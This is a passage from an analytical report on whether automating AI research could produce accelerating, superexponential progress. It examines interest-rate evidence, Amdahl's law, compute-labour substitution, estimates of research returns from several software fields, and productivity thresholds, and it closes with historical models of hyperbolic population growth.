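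High interest rates reduce the value of slow projects most. At 3 per cent, £100 due in two years is worth £94 today, and £100 due in ten years is worth £74. At 21 per cent, they are worth £68 and £15. If rates rose from 3 to 21 per cent, a ten-year project would have to pay about five times as much to stay equally attractive, but a two-year project only 1.4 times as much. Expected growth therefore favours software and quick construction over power stations and chip plants, even though the economic loop eventually requires all of them. Chip plants could still attract money if the expected price of chips rose enough to cover the higher rate.

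Borrowing by AI companies can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. An opinion article in Arab News argues that data centres now compete for savings with clean energy, defence and a US government deficit of nearly 6 per cent of GDP. The resulting rise in borrowing costs slows housing construction and delays long infrastructure projects.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates to test how soon investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up growth or threatens human survival. Either prospect should raise real interest rates, because people who expect rapid growth or fear extinction have less reason to save. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and his coauthors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly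 underestimating it. In May 2026, Sumner noted in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* that rates were still not extremely high.

Halperin prefers market prices to surveys because traders lose money when they are wrong. In an interview for Benzell and Fradkin's *Basil Halperin*, he complains that there is no good long-term prediction market on advanced AI. Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus do not have the same financial incentive.

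Interest rates are stronger evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth than against a modest chance of it. With the same θ and η, investors who were certain that growth would stay at 2 per cent for 15 years and then rise to 20 per cent for the next 15 would require about 12 per cent a year on a 30-year loan, instead of 3 per cent. If they gave this a 50 per cent chance, they would require about 5.1 per cent, and at a 10 per cent chance only about 3.3 per cent. The loan is worth most if growth stays slow, so that possibility has the most effect on its price.

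In principle, short-term and long-term rates could also distinguish the two kinds of growth. A steady exponential that had already become faster would raise both by similar amounts, whereas expected acceleration would raise long-term rates more.

The main reply, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that an extra pound matters less to people as they get richer, which would be true if growth only gave them more of what they already buy. But AI could also produce things that no amount of money buys today, such as a cure for dementia. A pound saved for that cure might be worth more than a pound spent now, so people might save more and interest rates could stay low or even fall. This weakens the inference from low rates to slow progress, but only for AI that benefits people, because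 someone who expected AI to cause extinction would have no reason to save for future cures.

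## When automation gives a one-time speed-up instead of acceleration

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and each step has to wait for the one before. AI then learns to do 80 of those days' work instantly. The project still takes 20 days, so research runs five times as fast. Further improvements in AI's speed at the automated work have no effect, because that work already takes no time. If the technology used to double every ten months, and improvements don't get harder to find, it now doubles every two months. The growth rate jumps once and then stays constant, which gives a steeper exponential.

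If AI takes over a share s of the sequential work and does it m times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/m)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The table gives some values.

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
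| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In every row, the speed-up from faster AI approaches a ceiling, and only automating more of the work raises that ceiling. Automating 90 per cent of the work instead of 80 doubles the ceiling, because it halves the work left for people. If that remaining share halved every year and AI did the rest instantly, research would double in speed every year and growth would be superexponential. Research would stop accelerating when the share stopped falling. The formula holds the result of each project fixed, so it leaves out one other source of acceleration, which is AI that keeps getting better at choosing which projects to run.

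*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, compares automation with hiring. If AI does half the tasks, staff can move to the other half, which is roughly like doubling the number of researchers. If AI does 90 per cent, it is like having ten times as many. These multiples match the last column of the table, but extra staff are less useful than extra speed. Ten times as many researchers can run ten projects at once, but they can't finish a chain of dependent steps ten times as fast. The exponent λ in Jones's model accounts for part of this problem. With λ at 0.5, ten times the staff makes research about 3.2 times as fast. But the model sets no upper limit on the speed-up from adding staff, even though dependent steps impose one.

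The essay's guess is that full automation would multiply the research workforce by about 100 but still have a limited effect. Progress might double in speed for some years, or AI might only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The essay cites an estimate that staff account for 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them with free AI would pay for at most 22 per cent more hardware. The additional labour could matter more than the saved wages, but according to the essay, the AI researchers would not have enough computing power to test all their ideas.

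### The same curve, ten times faster

In Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up, the path of AI progress changes from A(t), with human researchers, to A(10t). This compresses the curve in time without changing its type. An exponential that doubled every 12 months now doubles about every five weeks. A curve that was slowing down still slows down, and a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in 20 years does so in two. A one-time speed-up would still carry many of the dangers of acceleration, since AI would make 20 years' worth of progress in the two years it might take to pass a law.

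But a full tenfold speed-up requires more than faster researchers. Progress by human researchers also depends on staff and chips, whose numbers grow with calendar time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Fitting a decade of that growth into one year would require a 150,000-fold increase.

If AI makes researchers more productive while staff and chips grow no faster than before, progress speeds up only temporarily in Jones's model. Suppose that software efficiency and research inputs are both tripling every year, with λ and β both equal to 1, and that research suddenly becomes five times as productive. Software efficiency initially grows five times as fast as before, but as ideas get harder to find, its growth rate falls to 1.9 times its old value after six months, 1.4 times after a year and 1.1 times after two. Growth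 eventually returns to its old rate, leaving software five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, a lead of about 18 months. A one-time speed-up therefore produces a lasting steeper exponential only if improvements don't get harder to find, or if the other inputs speed up too.

### Complements and substitutes

Research needs labour to produce ideas and computing power to test them. If plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, economists call them substitutes. If extra labour achieves little without extra computing power, they are complements. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, covers both cases:

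F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1 − γ). The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but computing power doesn't, with γ set to 0.5.

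| Research labour | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour a company adds. Amdahl's law is the case where σ = 0.5. With γ at 0.2 and labour at m, the function gives 1/(0.2 + 0.8/m), which is Amdahl's formula for automating 80 per cent of the work.

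Losing researchers could slow AI progress a lot even if adding them would speed it up only a little. This weakens an argument by Chan and colleagues, who reason that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, so a far larger workforce could speed it up substantially. With σ at 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by 82 per cent, from 1 to 0.18, but multiplying labour by ten raises it by only 82 per cent, from 1 to 1.82.

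In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replace labour in Jones's equation with this function, assuming that AI can do all the research labour and that the stock of chips is fixed. The growth exponent p then approaches a different value in each case as AI labour becomes abundant. The last column uses λ = 1 and β = 0.72, one of the pairs tried earlier, and γ = 0.5.

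| Labour and computing power are | p approaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| substitutes (σ above 1) | 1 + λ − β | 1.28 |
| in between (σ = 1) | 1 + (1 − γ)λ − β | 0.78 |
| complements (σ below 1) | 1 − β | 0.28 |

With the same returns to research, growth is hyperbolic in the top row and keeps slowing in the other two. For complements, lasting acceleration would require a β below zero. A fixed staff of human researchers could then accelerate progress without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even without lasting acceleration, automation would give a burst of progress on the way to the ceiling.

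### Can labour replace experiments?

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with computing power should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices, using 27 yearly observations. The slope of this relationship on logarithmic scales is σ.

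The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to computing prices, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee. Computing power and labour are therefore strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A test that is informative about the largest models may have to be nearly as large as they are, so a useful experiment takes more computing power as models grow. They measured the number of such experiments as research computing power divided by the computing power used for training. More efficient algorithms do not raise this number, because they increase the effective size of both amounts in the same proportion. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative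 values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The first version uses better data. In the second version's favor, adding training computing power to the regression completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The second version has a more basic problem. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show how companies respond when it changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very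 different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90 per cent of research and development computing went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but it would bias both results if the true ratio changed over the decade.

The first version is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 but only by about one standard error. With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Training budgets also grew enormously while prices changed, so it is hard to separate a response to prices from general expansion. Data from four companies, measured this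 way, can't show which version is right.

### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. Their example is a system with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI can improve A₂ but not A₁. At the start, the process that AI can improve uses 99 of every 100 units of computing power, and the other uses 1. Doubling A₂ cuts the total from 100 units to 50.5, almost as much as doubling the efficiency of the whole system would. After A₂ has improved 1,024-fold, the total is about 1.1 units, and nearly all of it goes to the process that AI can't improve. That process still needs 1 unit however much A₂ improves, so overall efficiency can never rise more than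 100-fold.

The next table shows this system in the software feedback loop. AI does all the research on A₂ with a fixed stock of chips, and λ = 1 and β = 0.5. At its starting growth rate, A₂ would double in 12 months.

| Month | Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 16 | 14 | 3.0 |
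| 32 | 64 | 39 | 3.0 |
| 37 | 256 | 72 | 1.3 |
| 44 | 1,024 | 91 | 0.25 |
| 56 | 4,096 | 98 | 0.04 |

Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The system accelerates for more than two years without any outside help. If AI could improve the whole system in this way, the equation would give infinity at about month 35. Instead, growth peaks at about 3.3 times its starting rate and has almost stopped by the end of the fifth year. Efficiency still rises 72-fold by month 37, compared with about ninefold under a steady 12-month doubling.

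A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves reaches its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels are 50 per cent efficient, perfecting them can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have far more room to improve.

They expect from first principles that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes more. If AI later became good at improving the neglected part too, another spurt could begin. Similarly, AI may be better at improving algorithms than at other work, in which case algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the wider economy hardly changed.

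### Algorithms that need more computing power

If the benefits of better algorithms depend on having more chips, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than the historical record suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed individual components of a small model and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of model, but the changes made together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

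Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and Transformers at different model sizes. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, can process many pieces at once during training. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

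A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, and all the factors together multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the new architecture and the new rule account for 88 per cent of this total.

Measured progress can continue without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the design's advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. Anyone who credits researchers with all of the 63 per cent will overestimate how much automating research can achieve with a fixed number of chips.

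The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. Raising or lowering the difference between the two trends by 25 per cent changes the total, but the two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of it. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data and left out reasoning methods and other advances since 2023.

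Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong, and illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training computing power. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises.

They also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Developers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep getting more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them. Today's stock is already very large, so a new design as good as the Transformer would deliver its full advantage as soon as a company adopted it. But this would be a one-time gain, and sustaining the growth rate would require further discoveries of that size.

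### Ways round the bottlenecks

AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips by making each one smaller. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this does not affect whether growth accelerates. Growth can accelerate, though, if AI keeps getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform. Suppose progress is limited entirely by experiments, with λ at 1 and β at 0.72. Growth would accelerate if each doubling of software efficiency let researchers learn as much from experiments that were about 40 per cent smaller, because the same chips could then run about 65 per cent more of them.

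Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research could improve the methods. But the old rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text was also an extrapolation, and later work found it was wrong, partly because it was based on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues add that a valuable algorithm may show little benefit in small tests, or even perform worse than the one it would replace. Small experiments are probably most reliable for improvements that work equally well at every scale, but those were the least important ones in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

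Long training runs are less of an obstacle where post-training can replace them, though the minimum generation time still applies. The main reply to the concern about tasks that only people can do now is that AI will learn to do them. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but Chan and colleagues note that no data exist on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI takes over research tasks, but it includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would cancel the benefit.

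By Amdahl's law, if all research were sequential and AI instantly did the 26 per cent in Anthropic's August 2026 estimate, research would run only 1.35 times as fast, although AI also speeds up work that people still direct. Under the same assumptions, automating 80 per cent would make research 5 times as fast, and automating 99 per cent would make it 100 times as fast. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from the final fifth of the work, which probably includes the hardest tasks to automate.

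## Estimates of how strong the feedback is

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all the research on its own successors, so estimates of the feedback come mainly from research by people. Most are estimates of r, the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

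The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of the technology, g_A, divided by the growth rate of the research inputs, g_I. If an algorithm becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is about 1.6.

This works only if both quantities have been growing steadily. In Jones's model, the growth rate of the technology changes over time according to

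d(ln g_A)/dt = λg_I − βg_A

With steady growth, the right-hand side is zero and g_A/g_I equals λ/β, which is r. If progress is slowing, βg_A is larger than λg_I, so g_A/g_I is larger than r.

The error can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its research inputs by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. When the researchers fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, allowing for random jumps, they got an r of 0.825. An r of 2.4 implies a strong explosion after full automation, while 0.825 implies that progress would gradually slow.

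Stockfish has unusually good records. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds, and they also know how many points extra computing time adds. Erdil and his coauthors used the effect of computing time to convert Elo into efficiency, counting about 99 points as one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day. From 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. If AI did all the research, p would be about 0.92, and each doubling would take 6 per cent longer than the last.

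The standard error of r was 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, calls the result weak evidence against an explosion if AI research resembles work on chess programs. Another problem is that developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case the number of tests is both a cause and a result of progress.

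### Why both series are poorly measured

For most technologies, it is unclear whose work to count. The inputs to computer chess could be the people working on the best few programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. If the first group doubled six times and the second three times while efficiency doubled six times, the narrow count would give an r of 1 and the broad count an r of 2. Erdil and colleagues warn that such differences are largest in new fields, where a narrow group can grow very quickly from a small base.

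A count of researchers also leaves out the computing power they use. Suppose efficiency triples each year, the number of researchers doubles, and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. If the efficiency gains come entirely from adding researchers, r is about 1.6. If researchers and computing power contribute equally, with σ = 1 in the earlier production function, doubling both yields about 1.2 doublings of efficiency, but doubling researchers alone yields only 0.6. With a fixed stock of chips, the same data therefore imply acceleration under the first assumption and a slowdown under the second.

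Efficiency is no easier to measure, because analysts have to infer it from other data. They can track how much computing power a program needs to pass one test, but progress on a narrow test may be faster than progress in the field. Or they can fit a model to many results and estimate an average, but the average depends on the model. National statistics have the same problem. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent a year and the other close to zero. The estimates differ partly because they use different figures for GDP.

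Even good measurements may not separate λ from β. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity and the number of American researchers rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. They estimate r at about 0.25, close to the 0.32 found by Bloom and colleagues, but they could not reject a λ of zero. The data are therefore only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity, and anyone who relies on the estimate needs other reasons to believe that it did.

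### Estimates from other kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They combined this rate with the number of people publishing papers in each field and a deliberately vague initial assumption about λ and β.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
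| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That result depends on a rough figure for progress, which Erdil and colleagues derived by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to SAT solving. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate, because the single average rate of progress used for SAT solvers can't show whether the model fits.

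The figures also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision figure measures how much computing power training needs, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. The calculation for automated research requires a third kind, the efficiency of running a finished system.

Eth and Davidson (2025) studied this question for AI research itself in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues rely on this work, and on work by Erdil and colleagues, for the finding that growth in software efficiency slows when the number of human researchers stops growing.

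Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The earlier example, in which progress became ten times faster in about 17 months, used these estimates. The estimates suggest that r is above 1, but two of the three intervals include values well below 1.

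Small differences in r have large effects on the outcome. In the same example, with β still at 1.01 and the first doubling still 4.5 months, progress would take about 31 months to become ten times faster if r were 1.2, and about nine months if r were 1.9. At the ends of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, the shortest time is about five months, with r at 3.21. With r at 0.73 or 0.38, progress would never become ten times faster.

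The example also assumes that full automation arrives all at once. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a more gradual transition. As Ord describes the model, people and AI both supply research labour, and the AI share rises as AI becomes more efficient. The effect of r grows during the transition, because better software adds little labour while people still do most of the work.

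The value of β in the example is also doubtful. Erdil and colleagues initially assumed that β was equally likely to be above or below 1. Their final central estimates were 0.99 for computer vision and 1.02 for reinforcement learning, so the data barely changed their estimate of β, although they greatly narrowed the range for r. Ho and Whitfill's average of 1.01 is almost the same. If Ho and Whitfill started from a similar assumption, the data may provide little evidence about how sharply progress would accelerate, even if the value of r is right.

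Chan and colleagues list errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Crediting researchers with gains that depended on growing computing power makes the estimates too high. But most estimates cover only pre-training, and leaving out advances in post-training and in the tools that models use could make them too low. Counting researchers could also understate the value of more capable AI, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

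### A threshold of 15 per cent

An estimate of r describes research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, in September 2026, tried to work out whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still did much of the work. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1

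Each number is an elasticity. The first is r, calculated with all research inputs rather than labour alone. It is based on estimates that algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year and that staff and computing power were each growing about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs gives a return to research of 1.

The third number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training computing power is multiplied by e (about 2.7). The calculation defines capability as the exponential of the score, so this slope is the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in computing power, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency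 adds about 4.5 points.

There is almost no direct evidence for the second number, how much each point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for progress to accelerate. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort, which means each point must add more than about 15 per cent, compounded continuously. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

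Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. They concluded that the feedback was probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

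### How sensitive the result is

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates besides the one they use. The next table puts four of these rates into their formula, with everything else unchanged. Only the 15 per cent threshold is their own result; the other thresholds and the last column were calculated for this report.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
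|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

The tenfold rate estimates progress across all stages of developing a model, while the threefold rate covers only pre-training. If the tenfold rate is right, the reported fourfold gain in productivity is enough for acceleration, because it equals about 9 per cent per point and the threshold is 7. If productivity has only doubled, the gain is ln 2/16, or about 4 per cent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

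Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. They mention OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows the starting share. If total research effort was growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be 23 per cent with threefold algorithmic progress and 11 per cent with tenfold progress. The reported gain would be below both thresholds.

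The 9 per cent figure is below the 15 per cent threshold, but it is also an average over 16 points, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to raise productivity more than earlier ones, as the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first point added almost nothing and the gain per point then rose steadily, the last point would have to add about 17 per cent for productivity to quadruple, which is above the threshold. If productivity only doubled, with the same steady rise, the last point would add about 9 per cent.

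### What self-reported productivity leaves out

The fourfold figure comes from asking Anthropic's engineers how much Claude helped them. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got answers of 1.4 to 2 times in a 2026 survey of technical workers. Over 16 points, those answers would give an increase of 2 to 4 per cent per point. The surveys asked different people about different work, so part of the gap between their results may be real.

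People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. They may also count work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart, as if it were worth as much as their main project. A controlled experiment avoids these problems by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. Becker and colleagues (2025) found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. This is compatible with a large gain in 2026, but it makes the starting point of the calculation uncertain. If AI was slowing Anthropic's engineers at first, their productivity has risen more than fourfold since.

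Counting output instead of asking people can also mislead. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But a longer program is not necessarily better, and a line count includes unneeded code as well as code that improved a model.

Even an accurate measure of engineers' productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes to research in proportion to that share, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. The gain per point is then 3 per cent, below even the 7 per cent threshold.

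The comparison also combines data from different models. The engineers answered a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the difference between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The calculation also requires the effect of making AI one point more capable, whereas the survey measured the effect of having AI at all. Some of the gain since early 2025 may have come from engineers learning to use the tools, or from running many more copies of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest isolating the effect of capability with an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers more capable models.

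### Estimating the effect without surveys

Another way to estimate the missing number is to work out how many extra copies of an AI researcher would match a one-point gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on the trade-off between training a better model and spending more computing power to run an existing one. That research implies that one point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is a tenth, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort.

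On these figures, reaching the 15 per cent threshold would require spending at least half the research budget on running AI, and all of it at the low end of the range. With tenfold algorithmic progress, the required share would be between a quarter and a half. No company has published its share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. They also warn that the trade-off figures are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models. Still, this method does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity, and it also suggests that the feedback is below the threshold.

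There is a little direct evidence on how well AI turns extra computing power into discoveries. METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, which people also compete to do. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. At first the agents found some improvements for much less, but after spending a few thousand dollars they found almost no more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that running more AI researchers currently adds little once the easy improvements are gone. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and more capable agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

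### Why r can be above 1 without acceleration today

These findings are compatible with an r above 1, because people still do much of the work and better software does not add more people. If research effort rises as A^s, where A is algorithmic efficiency, progress on fixed inputs accelerates only if s is above 1/r, as shown earlier. With r at 1.39, s must exceed 0.72.

The fourfold survey figure implies an s of about 0.56 (0.087 times 6.5), and a twofold gain implies 0.28. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, an s of 0.56 gives a growth exponent p of about 0.78, so progress would slow down if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Full automation would raise s to 1 and p to 1.39, as in the earlier example, even though ideas would be just as hard to find.

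Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close to it. An explosion could therefore begin without any change in r, as AI takes over more of the work. But a measured r above 1 does not show that full automation is near or that the remaining human tasks will be easy to automate.

### What a local estimate cannot settle

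All these estimates describe the feedback near levels of technology already reached. But Ord's test for a finite end date covers the whole path, so strong feedback at one level can make up for weak feedback at another. For example, an upward bend at every point in the curve relating progress to technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for growth to be singular.

Suppose p is 0.9 for the first ten doublings and 1.39 afterwards, and the first doubling takes a year. For about 14 years, an analyst would correctly measure a p below 1 and might conclude that progress would keep slowing indefinitely. In the continuous equation, A would reach infinity about seven years later. If the order of the two values were reversed, early measurements would imply that A would reach infinity by a finite date, but it would not. The chess estimate therefore cannot rule out a later explosion, and Ho and Whitfill's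 estimates cannot establish that one would continue.

Ord also objects that the equation kA^p assumes part of the answer, because it makes all superexponential growth reach infinity in finite time. A better estimate of p tests the choice of function only if the data cover a wide enough range of A to show whether p is changing. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI runs into computational and physical limits, but are uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

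## Economic history: successive exponentials or one accelerating curve

Checking whether a growth exponent stays the same over many doublings requires a long record. AI research has only a short one, but estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years. By the usual figures, world output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, or between 15 and 16 doublings. The earliest doublings probably took millennia, and the latest took 19 years. Participants in this debate agree that growth has sped up since ancient times, but disagree about whether it sped up continuously, roughly along a hyperbola, or in a few jumps between long periods of steadier growth.

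### A hyperbola for world population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a difference between people and other animals. In most species, crowding increases competition and slows population growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better and grow faster. The three engineers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

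N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here N is world population and τ is the number of years left before 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The curve is a hyperbola with p of about 2.01, so the growth rate is almost proportional to population and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

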